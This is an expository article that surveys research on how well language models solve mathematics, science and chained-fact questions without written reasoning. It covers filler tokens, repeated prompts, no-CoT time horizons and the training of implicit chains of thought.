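The science questions have four options each and come in three tiers of difficulty. The easy tier comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The medium tier comes from the natural-science part of MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and the hard tier from GPQA Diamond.

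### Scores from a single pass

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the number of questions in each tier in brackets. The models in the last three rows can write before they answer.

| Model | Size | Maths easy (50) | Medium (50) | Hard (70) | Very hard (30) | Science easy (50) | Medium (70) | Hard (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 4B | 90 | 58 | 33 | 20 | 88 | 74 | 41 |
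| JevAny-4B | 4B | 92 | 60 | 39 | 20 | 96 | 84 | 44 |
| H2O Lightning | 4B | 98 | 72 | 44 | 43 | 92 | 80 | 44 |
| StartLux Instant | 4B | 98 | 88 | 43 | 40 | 96 | 84 | 46 |
| Clef-Flash | 9B | 94 | 68 | 51 | 17 | 98 | 94 | 48 |
| GLiDE | 27B | 98 | 86 | 64 | 30 | 96 | 87 | 55 |
| Jev | undisclosed | 100 | 84 | 63 | 30 | 96 | 94 | 71 |
| StartLux Auto | 4B | 98 | 90 | 81 | 47 | 90 | 86 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Luna | undisclosed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 98 | 96 | 88 |
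| GPT-6 Sol | undisclosed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 91 |

Of the seven 4B models in the benchmark that answer without written reasoning, five got at least 90% of the easy mathematics problems right. A model this size therefore seems able to pick the answer to a three-step word problem in a single pass.

On the hard tier, the same seven models scored 33 to 53%. Assuming a model guesses whenever it can't solve a problem, they solved 11 to 37% of the problems. The seven open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters scored 47 to 71%, which means they solved 29 to 61% under the same assumption.

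The AIME tier has only 30 problems, so it is weak evidence about any one model. StartLux Instant got 12 right (40%), but a guesser would average seven or eight and get at least 12 about one time in twenty. Pooling the models helps somewhat, though they all faced the same 30 problems, so their answers aren't independent trials. Together, the seven 4B models got 58 of 210 right (28%), and the seven larger ones got 67 (32%). The best single-pass score was Sieve-31B's 14, and a guesser would get at least 14 less than once in a hundred tries. GPT-6 Luna, which reasons in writing, got 29. The larger models may therefore solve a few AIME problems in one pass, but there's no good evidence that 4B models solve any.

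StartLux Auto also got only 14 of the AIME problems right, although it can write out its reasoning. It stops after 4,096 thinking tokens, which is probably too few for many of these problems.

In science, Jev scores 71% on the hard tier, 11 points above any other single-pass score. Zhuang and colleagues list GPQA Diamond results from the Decision Index, corrected so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper 100. Jev scores 71 on this scale, compared with 42 for the better of two open 27B models. Graduate-level science depends heavily on remembered facts, and larger models remember more, so a reasonable guess is that Jev has well over 27 billion parameters. *SO-Arena* lists whether Jev reasons before answering as undisclosed.

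Jeva-4B, a 4B model, got 60% on the hard, graduate-level science tier, while the other six models got 40 to 46%. But it had the lowest score of the seven on both easier, school-level tiers. This pattern is strange enough that no conclusion should depend on its result.

### One model with its thinking off and on

GLiDE and GPT-6 Luna differ in size, training data and other ways besides whether they write out their reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of writing. StartLux's AutoThink models allow a much cleaner comparison. AutoThink first computes the probabilities of the option letters in a single pass. If the highest probability falls below a threshold, it writes a chain of thought and computes the probabilities again. It then averages the two sets to get its final answer, giving the second three-quarters of the weight. Adjusting the threshold makes the same model write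 a chain of thought always, never or only when it is unsure.

*SO-Arena* tested the 4B version in all three modes on the medium and hard tiers, which exclude AIME. The model answered 50.8% of the 120 mathematics problems correctly with thinking always off and 92.5% with it always on. Corrected for guessing, those scores are about a third and 90%. When the model chose whether to think, it scored 87.5%, so it was sometimes confident in a wrong answer.

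| | Mathematics (120) | Science (150) |
|---|---|---|
| StartLux AutoThink 4B, never thinking | 50.8 | 58.7 |
| StartLux Instant 4B | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| GLiDE 27B | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| StartLux AutoThink 4B, always thinking | 92.5 | 70.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100.0 | 91.3 |

StartLux Instant, in the second row, is the same size as AutoThink, but its developers trained it only to answer in one pass. They also let earlier parts of the prompt draw on later parts, which an ordinary language model can't do, and averaged the parameters of four training runs. It scored 11 points higher in mathematics than AutoThink did with thinking off. Written reasoning therefore adds about 31 points over the better single-pass model, compared with 42 over AutoThink with thinking off. The 31-point gain is still larger than the gap between a 4B and a 27B model in the table.

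Four families of decision models come in a small version and a 27B version, which gives another estimate of the effect of size. On average, the 27B version scored 14.4 points higher in mathematics and 8.3 points higher in science, though part of the gain comes from the newer generation of Qwen it is built on. Turning on thinking in AutoThink added 41.7 points in mathematics and 12.0 in science. On the hard mathematics tier alone, thinking added 52.9 points, while moving to the larger version added 13.6.

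Mathematics is unusual in this respect. When the models had to choose actions in software tools, using the larger version added 25.6 points, while thinking added only 2.6.

Written reasoning is also slow. On a single high-end graphics processor, StartLux Instant took 35 milliseconds per question on average, GLiDE took 113, and StartLux Auto took just over 3 seconds. The slowest 1% of questions took StartLux Auto nearly 22 seconds or more.

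Zhuang and colleagues tested their models at five sizes. The scores below use the corrected scale, on which guessing earns 0. The two smallest sizes have no AutoThink version.

| Size | GPQA Diamond, Instant | GPQA Diamond, AutoThink | GSM8K, Instant | GSM8K, AutoThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 7 | – | 25 | – |
| 2B | 12 | – | 42 | – |
| 4B | 29 | 42 | 64 | 95 |
| 9B | 33 | 48 | 64 | 94 |
| 27B | 35 | 63 | 80 | 96 |

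Going from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised graduate science scores by only 7 points in a single pass, but by 22 points with written reasoning. One explanation is that the larger model knows more of the relevant science but needs written reasoning to combine it. Another is that StartLux trained its 27B model less on quick answers, with about 0.8 million examples in the first stage, compared with 2.7 million for the other models. All the scores are also somewhat inflated, because the developers chose between training recipes by their results on these same tests and trained on GSM8K's practice problems.

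On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions far harder than GPQA, no StartLux model scored more than 1.4 points above chance, with or without written reasoning.

### Why mathematics gains more than science

Earlier work also found that the benefit of written reasoning depends on the subject. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between written reasoning and direct answers from 110 papers. Written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories combined, it raised accuracy from 56.1% to 56.8%.

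The study then tested 14 models on 20 question sets and found the same pattern. Written reasoning raised scores by up to 41.6 points on MATH and 66.9 on GSM8K. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. These models are now old, but the StartLux results from two years later are similar.

Sprague and colleagues also split the work into planning (turning a word problem into equations) and execution (calculating the result). Written reasoning helped mainly with execution. Models did even better when they wrote only the equations and a conventional solver did the rest. Developers building software around a fast model can therefore often use a few lines of code instead of a chain of thought.

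This probably also explains the modest gain in science. Of the 80 GPQA questions in *SO-Arena*, 71 are from physics and chemistry. Some of these need a calculation, which writing helps with, and others need a fact. AutoThink with thinking always on came within 8 points of GPT-6 Luna in mathematics but was 21 points behind in science, as we would expect if a 4B model lacks many of the facts.

### Open answers

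Without options to choose from, single-pass scores on mathematics are much lower.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three chat models with no separate thinking mode. In one condition, the prompt asked for the answer alone, and replies were capped at 32 tokens for GSM8K, MMLU and ARC, 64 for MATH, and 256 for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. In the other, the models could write up to 2,048 tokens. Each entry gives the percentage of correct answers without and then with written reasoning, on 800 questions from each set except HumanEval, which has 164.

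| Question set | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

These are not strict single-pass scores because the caps are too loose. The true single-pass scores on MATH are, if anything, lower than 16.8% and 4.7%. The scores also come from 2024 models, and a newer small model trained to answer immediately would probably do better.

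Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, got similar results on a sample of 100 GSM8K problems. Llama-3.1-8B scored 18% when it answered directly and 81% when it could reply freely, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 5% and 43%. They also compared prompts and found that asking for steps made little difference on GSM8K, since recent models tend to write them out anyway.

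Kurtulush's most useful result comes from sorting the problems by how many steps they need, measured in equations for MATH and calculator operations for GSM8K. The figures are for Qwen-2.5-32B.

| Steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, answer only | 45.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| MATH, with reasoning | 88.3% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| GSM8K, answer only | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
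| GSM8K, with reasoning | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

Accuracy with written reasoning hardly falls as problems get longer, which suggests that longer problems aren't much harder in other ways. Without written reasoning, the model solves about half of the GSM8K problems with up to three steps, and its accuracy drops sharply beyond that. Only 14 problems in the sample have seven steps or more. The study's similar breakdown for HumanEval can't be right, because its answer-only figures average about 16%, while the overall score for the same model and condition is 62.2%.

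Memorization of published answers doesn't explain most of the drop. When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems, the answer-only scores of the two small models changed little, from 23.1% to 19.2% and from 13.8% to 14.1%. The 32B model lost 9.5 points, so it may have memorized some answers.

### The trouble with giving a benchmark a circuit class

Kurtulush explains the results by assigning each question set to a class from complexity theory. GSM8K and MATH are assigned to P-complete, the class of efficiently solvable problems that seem hardest to solve in parallel. MMLU and ARC are assigned to TC⁰, which a single pass can handle, and HumanEval is placed in between. Kurtulush predicted that written reasoning would help on GSM8K and MATH, and would have no effect or even do harm on MMLU and ARC.

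The first half of the prediction held, but the predicted harm didn't appear. The complexity-class labels explain very little of this result. A complexity class describes how the computation a task needs grows as its inputs get longer, and the inputs in a fixed list of exam questions don't get longer. GSM8K problems have at most eight steps of simple arithmetic, which puts them in TC⁰ as well, so a shallow circuit could solve the problems that models fail in one pass.

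The theorem that inspired the labels doesn't apply to these tests either. Kurtulush acknowledges that, for these models, it would apply only to prompts longer than 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens.

The labels also failed a check that Kurtulush had registered in advance. A fourth model, Gemma-2-27B, classified a sample of questions by the basic operation each required. Its choices matched the assigned labels for 96% of GSM8K questions but only 1.5% of ARC questions. ARC had been labeled as parity, but Gemma classified most of its questions as looking up facts. Overall agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the target of 0.7.

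High scores on MMLU and ARC have a more ordinary explanation, which Kurtulush also raises. Both sets have been on the internet for years, so models may have seen the questions in training, and even if they haven't, most of the questions test recall of a fact. None of these objections affects the breakdown by steps, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

### Taking a finished chain away

Another way to test a model without its chain of thought is to let it write the chain and then remove it. In experiments by He and colleagues, who also proved bounds on what any model can do after such a removal, four open reasoning models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters each solved problems in their thinking blocks. The researchers then replaced the contents of each block with filler tokens, random tokens or copies of the question, or left it empty, and forced the model to state its answer within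 64 tokens.

When filler replaced the chain of thought, the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. They still solved 13 to 33% of the problems, with the 32B model solving the most. On AIME, the researchers tested only that model, Qwen3-32B, and its accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 points on the 2025 problems.

They also damaged the chain in ways that kept some of its content. When they cut off the end of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME, the results were:

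| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy | Chains that already contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Accuracy stays just below the share of reasoning chains in which the answer has already appeared. Apparently, the model can rarely finish a partial AIME solution without writing out the remaining steps.

Shuffling the sentences of a chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or question set. One of the sentences usually states the answer, and the model only has to find it. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain. The models then solved no AIME problems and a third of MATH-500, although the answer still appeared in 33 to 45% of these token-shuffled chains.

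He and colleagues suggest that recovering an answer from scrambled tokens takes serial work that one pass can't do. But in their own theory, they construct two models that write exactly the same chains, one of which keeps perfect accuracy after scrambling while the other falls to chance. A drop after scrambling can therefore come entirely from how a model reads its chain. The model may simply never have seen such jumbled text in training, and so can't tell which number is the answer.

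### Is removing the chain a fair test?

A model that has learned to reason in a thinking block and then copy out the result may not attempt to solve the problem when the block is empty. If so, the 13 to 33% that remains on MATH-500 understates what a single pass can do.

Experiments on small transformers by He and colleagues support this worry. Models that learned to compute parity with a chain of thought performed at chance without it, although most models trained without a chain could solve the task.

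However, the MATH-500 result is close to that of a model that had no chain to remove. Qwen3-32B solved 33% of MATH-500 with its chain removed. Qwen-2.5-32B, which has no thinking block, solved 31.9% of Kurtulush's MATH questions when it had to give only the answer. Both tests allowed 64 tokens. The models and the samples of problems differ, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that disruption from removing the chain isn't the main reason for the low score. General 32B models of this kind seem able to solve about a third of these problems without written reasoning, and the small models did worse.

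Neither test shows what a model could learn to do if trained for single-pass answers. The StartLux models provide some evidence, because Zhuang and colleagues also tested them on DecisionPivot, a set of generated decisions about matters such as schedules, filters and policies. The questions mostly come in pairs that differ in one detail, and a model has to get both right. The 27B AutoThink model got 48.0% of the pairs right with its reasoning switched off and 86.9% with it on. The 27B Instant model, trained only to answer in a single pass, got 75.4%. At 9B, AutoThink got 22.3% with reasoning off and 59.9% with it on, while Instant got 47.5%. At both sizes, Instant closed at least two-thirds of the gap between AutoThink's scores with and without reasoning.

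In *SO-Arena*'s mathematics, the 4B Instant model recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost by answering without written reasoning. It rose from 50.8% to 61.7%, compared with 92.5% with written reasoning. The generated decisions reuse a few procedures that a model can practise thousands of times, whereas competition problems each tend to need their own sequence of steps, which probably leaves much less to learn in advance.

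## Chained facts and easy mathematics answered without writing

Competition problems mix recall, algebra and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which part failed. Questions that chain facts together are easier to analyse. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two lookups: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon the bridge. Unless the model has a shortcut, it can't start the second lookup until it has finished the first. A model that writes out its steps can write "John Lennon" and look up his spouse in a later pass, but a model that answers in a single pass has to do both lookups in one run through its layers.

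### Why the second lookup can come too late

The most detailed study of this in small models, *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), covers six models that are now old. Three of them have 6.9 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The researchers built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out what a model had worked out by a given layer, they copied its internal state at one word into a second prompt that leads the model to name whatever the state represents.

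When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the lookups typically went like this:

1. In the early layers, the model finds the performer at the word "Imagine". The bridge first became readable there at layer 9, on average.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information from that word to the last word of the prompt.
3. At the last word, the model finds the spouse. The answer first became readable there between layers 13 and 14, on average.

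The team also collected questions where the model knew both facts separately but couldn't combine them. On these, the bridge became readable only around layer 12. The right answer appeared at the last word in 40% of cases, around layer 17, compared with 74% of cases when the model succeeded.

A delay of a few layers can matter because a model stores its facts in the weights of particular layers. If the weights that link Lennon to Ono are in layer 10, a lookup that starts at layer 15 can't use them. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and continuing the pass from there, so that the state went through the layers in between again. In up to 66% of the failed cases, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Counting any pair of layers that worked as a success inflates that figure, but the result suggests that the models often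 had the fact and reached it too late.

The real order is probably messier than the three steps. In Llama 3 8B, the answer became readable at the last word slightly before the bridge did, on average at layer 13.5 compared with 14.3, though the two averages cover different questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether successive hops correspond to successive layers at all.

### Two and three hops in frontier models

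For years, models did poorly on two-hop questions without writing out their reasoning, except where they had memorized the answer or found a shortcut. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested whether this had changed. Each question starts with a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death, and uses that number to look up something else. One two-hop question asks who won the chemistry Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall that technetium is element 43, and then that George de Hevesy won the 1943 prize. A three-hop question might also ask for the winner's day of birth.

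The model's response must begin with the answer, or it counts as wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge explains few of its failures when it must answer immediately.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
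| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The filler is a count from 1 to 300, placed after the question in the prompt. GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% of the two-hop and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini scores are somewhat less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores.

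How well a model knows the facts also matters. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%.

Looking up a fact that depends on an earlier lookup is much harder than looking up several independent facts. With the question repeated five times, Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, 85.7% of the time. When it instead had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%.

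Greenblatt then put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt, so the model only had to match entries. With repeats, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The main obstacle therefore seems to be recalling a fact late in the pass. This fits the results from the older small models, because attention can probably copy from the prompt in many layers, while a memorized fact may be available in only a few. Software that needs a single-pass answer should probably supply the facts in the prompt, though a 4B model might still not match Opus 4.5.

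### Filler tokens and repeated problems

Filler tokens are tokens with no useful content, such as dots or a count from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. They are part of the prompt, so the model still answers from one forward pass. If they help, the model must be using the extra positions to compute something.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that two models released before 2024, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on common question sets when filler, such as a row of dots, came before the answer. It also shows that a transformer with only 34 million parameters and four layers can learn to use filler. Given a list of short digit strings, the model had to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. It solved the task perfectly with dots before the answer but failed without them, even with five times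 as many training steps.

The model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included chains of thought that wrote out the sum of every pair, steps that don't depend on each other. It didn't learn this from chains in which later steps used earlier results. Ordinary written reasoning mostly has such dependent steps, so Pfau and colleagues doubted that the language models of the time would benefit from the dots.

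Larger models have since become able to benefit from extra tokens without being trained specifically to do so. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and required an immediate answer. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and so did stating the problem five times.

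| Model | Problem once | Problem five times | Count to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 (671B) | 28.2% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1% | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% |

Opus 4.5 seems to benefit from the filler itself, not just from trying harder when the prompt mentions extra space to think. When Greenblatt kept that sentence but left out the filler, the model scored 45.8%. It scored 51.1% when the prompt included the filler but called it a distraction. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting.

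Repeating the problem helps weaker models more than adding filler does, perhaps because a model processes each token using only the text before it. It processes the start of the first copy without access to the question at the end, but by the second copy it can use the whole problem.

### Extra room without extra depth

A filler token, such as a dot, goes through the same stack of layers as the rest of the prompt. What the model computes at layer 20 of one dot is available to later tokens only from layer 21 upwards. Unlike a token of written reasoning, a dot that was already in the prompt can't carry a result back to the first layer, so adding dots can't make a chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers.

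Filler tokens let a model do more work in parallel. In the three-string task, each dot can add one pair of strings at the same time as the others, and the next layer can check whether a third string cancels any of the sums. A longer list needs more dots but no more layers. Filler can't get a model past its limit on long lists of permutations, because it doesn't add sequential steps.

Surprisingly, some of the biggest gains from filler come on problems with a chain of dependent steps. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two very large open models on small systems of equations in which each unknown has to be worked out from the last. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question had no effect on any of the team's tasks.

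To see what the models were doing, Brauer and colleagues converted the internal state at each layer and position into token probabilities, as if it had come from the last layer. Without filler, DeepSeek's intermediate results appeared at the answer position, with early ones in lower layers and late ones in higher layers. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the team moved the dots' stored states from one problem into another, the model's answer changed about a third of the time, so the model relies on what it computes at the dots.

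The most likely explanation is that the model has enough layers for these problems but struggles to fit everything into a few positions at the end of the prompt. A similar test used sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. When DeepSeek got one wrong with filler, both numbers were still readable in its internal states, but their sum was missing.

### Measuring unwritten reasoning in minutes

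Accuracy percentages on different question sets are hard to compare, so Redwood Research converts them into a time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model solves half the time without a chain of thought. If the horizon is three minutes, the tasks take a person three minutes, but the model might answer in a second.

The method first needs a human time for every question, meaning the average for someone with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some of the 43 benchmarks came with measured times. For others, Redwood ran small trials, and for the rest Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing measured examples. The team then fitted a curve to each model's success rate. With *t* for the human time, the curve has the form

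$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}},$$

where *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is the horizon.

Without writing, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. Across models since 2019, this horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. A second measure rates each question by the fewest thinking tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. On that measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days and was about 1,500 tokens for GPT-5.5. When models are allowed to write, their horizon on software tasks doubles about twice as fast, and Redwood attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

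Greenblatt's earlier estimate for Opus 4.5 on mathematics was about 3.5 minutes, doubling every nine months. In the set of 907 problems, Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 solved about half of the three-to-four-minute problems when it saw each problem five times.

The two figures are similar but measure different things. Greenblatt's covers only competition mathematics, while Redwood's also covers coding, knowledge, puzzles and safety tests. When Redwood split its results by subject, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days, and nine months falls within that range. The two figures also base their minutes on different people. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical AIME qualifier would take. Such a student solves a given problem faster than most people, so a problem that takes them three minutes is harder than one that takes most people three minutes. Repeating the problem also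 lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1.3.

GPT-5.5 later scored 39% on what appears to be nearly the same set of mathematics problems, below Opus 4.5's 45% for problems stated once. GPT-5.5's three-minute result therefore doesn't mean that it matches Opus 4.5 at solving mathematics problems without writing out the steps.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of the scale

Redwood's trend pointed to a no-CoT time horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that OpenAI's new model probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute got 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

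The test used 37 of the same benchmarks, and the interface reported no reasoning tokens. Both models' sizes are undisclosed.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GSM1k (grade-school word problems) | 84% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
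| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. This test belongs to the suite's abstract reasoning group, so the links were probably in the prompt, as they were in the tables that Opus 4.5 handled well. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra can recall ten facts in a row.

The scores clearly rose a lot, but the estimate in minutes is uncertain. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which leaves too few failures to fit a curve. A direct fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives 2.5 hours. To correct for the lack of long tasks, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When a reader asked what justified that assumption, the team replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, and that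 the estimate stays between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours for other choices of imaginary tasks.

Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra has nearly mastered gives 9 minutes instead. Sixteen benchmarks give a usable horizon by themselves, ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in an agent's actions, with a median of two to three minutes. That median understates Astra's overall horizon because it leaves out the tasks Astra does best. The mathematics figure, 15 or 24 minutes depending on the calculation, is more trustworthy because it doesn't rely on imaginary tasks.

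The curve is also very shallow. With the imaginary benchmarks included, Astra reaches 50% at about 19 minutes but 80% at only a minute and a half. The 80% figure matters more to a developer who needs reliable answers.

Astra reportedly runs its input through some of its layers more than once. Some of its advantage on serial tasks may therefore come from extra depth, which the other models in these comparisons may not have.

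### Memorized answers and shortcuts

A model may answer correctly right away because it has seen the answer before. Greenblatt first tried MATH and past AIME papers, and Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90% of the problems without writing out any reasoning. Its accuracy was unrelated to the difficulty of the problems, which is a strong sign of memorization. On the 907 replacement problems, taken from middle-school contests and obscure Hungarian contests, accuracy fell steadily as the problems got harder.

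This is a reason to distrust high single-pass scores on MATH from large models, perhaps including Jev's 63% on the hard tier of *SO-Arena*, which uses MATH problems. The small models in Kurtulush's tests can't have memorized much of MATH, since they got only 5 to 17% of it right.

Chained facts invite a different shortcut. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" appear together so often that a model could link them without ever identifying the performer. Biran and colleagues therefore removed every question that a model still got right after they deleted either the song or the word "performer". Greenblatt chained facts that have nothing to do with each other, such as atomic numbers and Oscar winners, and chose them so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The questions also avoid phrases like "17th US president", which a model may treat as just another name for Andrew Johnson.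 After these precautions, memorized combinations seem an unlikely explanation for Gemini's 60%. (Models can also pick up shortcuts when developers train them to skip steps.)

In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) hid the reasoning in another way. In 4,000 items, they instructed models to reply in one language (German, for example) if one statement was true and in another (such as English) if a different statement was true, so the language of the first word showed the model's conclusion. GPT-4.5 chose correctly 74.7% of the time, GPT-4o mini 39.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 21.7%.

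Replying in the foreign language was always correct, so a model that always replied in English would score zero however well it reasoned. As a check, Hagendorff and Fabi reversed 800 items so that English was correct, and models averaged 86.5%. This rules out only a habit of always switching language, though they take it as evidence against shortcuts. A model that never switches would have scored 100% on the reversed items, so the weaker models' low scores may reflect a habit of answering in the language of the prompt.

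### How small models compare

None of the models in Greenblatt's tests has a published size under 10 billion parameters, so those tests provide no two-hop score for a small model. The only small model among the 14 frontier models Redwood tested is GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Redwood separately analysed 35 open-weight models of different sizes. The three-minute horizon is for GPT-5.5 and is not an estimate for a small model.

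The 2024 study by Biran and colleagues shows that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters can answer some two-hop questions in one pass. It doesn't show how often, because the researchers picked similar numbers of successes and failures to compare. GPT-4 scored only 9.7% on Greenblatt's questions, so a 4B model would probably score very low on them, though newer training might help.

GPT-5.5 solved 84% of the easy math word problems in GSM1k, which were not multiple choice. The 7B and 8B models that Kurtulush tested solved 23% and 14% of GSM8K, a similar benchmark, when told to give only the answer. This comparison is rough, and the gap between current small and large models is probably narrower, because the two small models date from 2024.

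Results on filler tokens for small models conflict. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that smaller models, including Llama-3.1-8B and the very small open model SmolLM, tend to gain from almost any extra tokens on MMLU and ARC. But the best type and number of tokens varied by model, and picking the best of many settings can make noise look like a gain. Using more than 64 padding tokens severely hurt the performance of every model except Llama.

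*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that filler did not help a model that scored 0% without it, and that most kinds of filler did serious harm when the prompt included ten worked examples. Greenblatt similarly found that filler made almost no difference for weak models. Repeating the question seems safer to try with a small model. It needs no training, and a few extra copies of a short question add very little delay because a model reads its prompt in parallel.

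## Training a small model to do the steps internally

Developers can also train a model until its layers carry out steps that it would otherwise have to write. Researchers call the result an internalised, or implicit, chain of thought. Unlike filler and repeated questions, this training changes the model's parameters. Much of the research uses multiplying long numbers as the task, because the written method is always the same and language models do very badly when they don't write out the steps.

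### Why the middle digits are hard

Take 1234 × 5678. Long multiplication breaks this into 16 products of single digits, called partial products. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. Digit *k* of the answer is then

$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + r_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

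where $r_k$ is the carry into the next place and $r_{-1}$ is 0.

In 1234 × 5678 = 7,006,652, the units digit depends on only one partial product, 4 × 8 = 32, so we write 2 and carry 3. The thousands place has four partial products (4 × 5, 3 × 6, 2 × 7 and 1 × 8), which add up to 60. Adding the carry of 6 from the hundreds place gives 66, so the thousands digit is 6. But that carry depends on the three partial products in the hundreds place and the carry from the tens place, which in turn depends on two partial products and the carry from the units. The thousands digit therefore depends on ten of the 16 partial products.

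Multiplication belongs to TC⁰, so if a small model fails at it, the theory of shallow circuits isn't the reason.

In the experiments below, the models write the product one digit per pass, lowest digit first, so the answers aren't strictly single-pass. But the models don't write out partial products or carries, so they have to compute those in their layers.

### Removing the written steps a few at a time

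*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an early method. A teacher model writes out its steps, and a second network, the emulator, learns to predict the teacher's internal states from the question alone. With GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), the method reached 97% accuracy when multiplying two four-digit numbers but only 10% with five-digit numbers.

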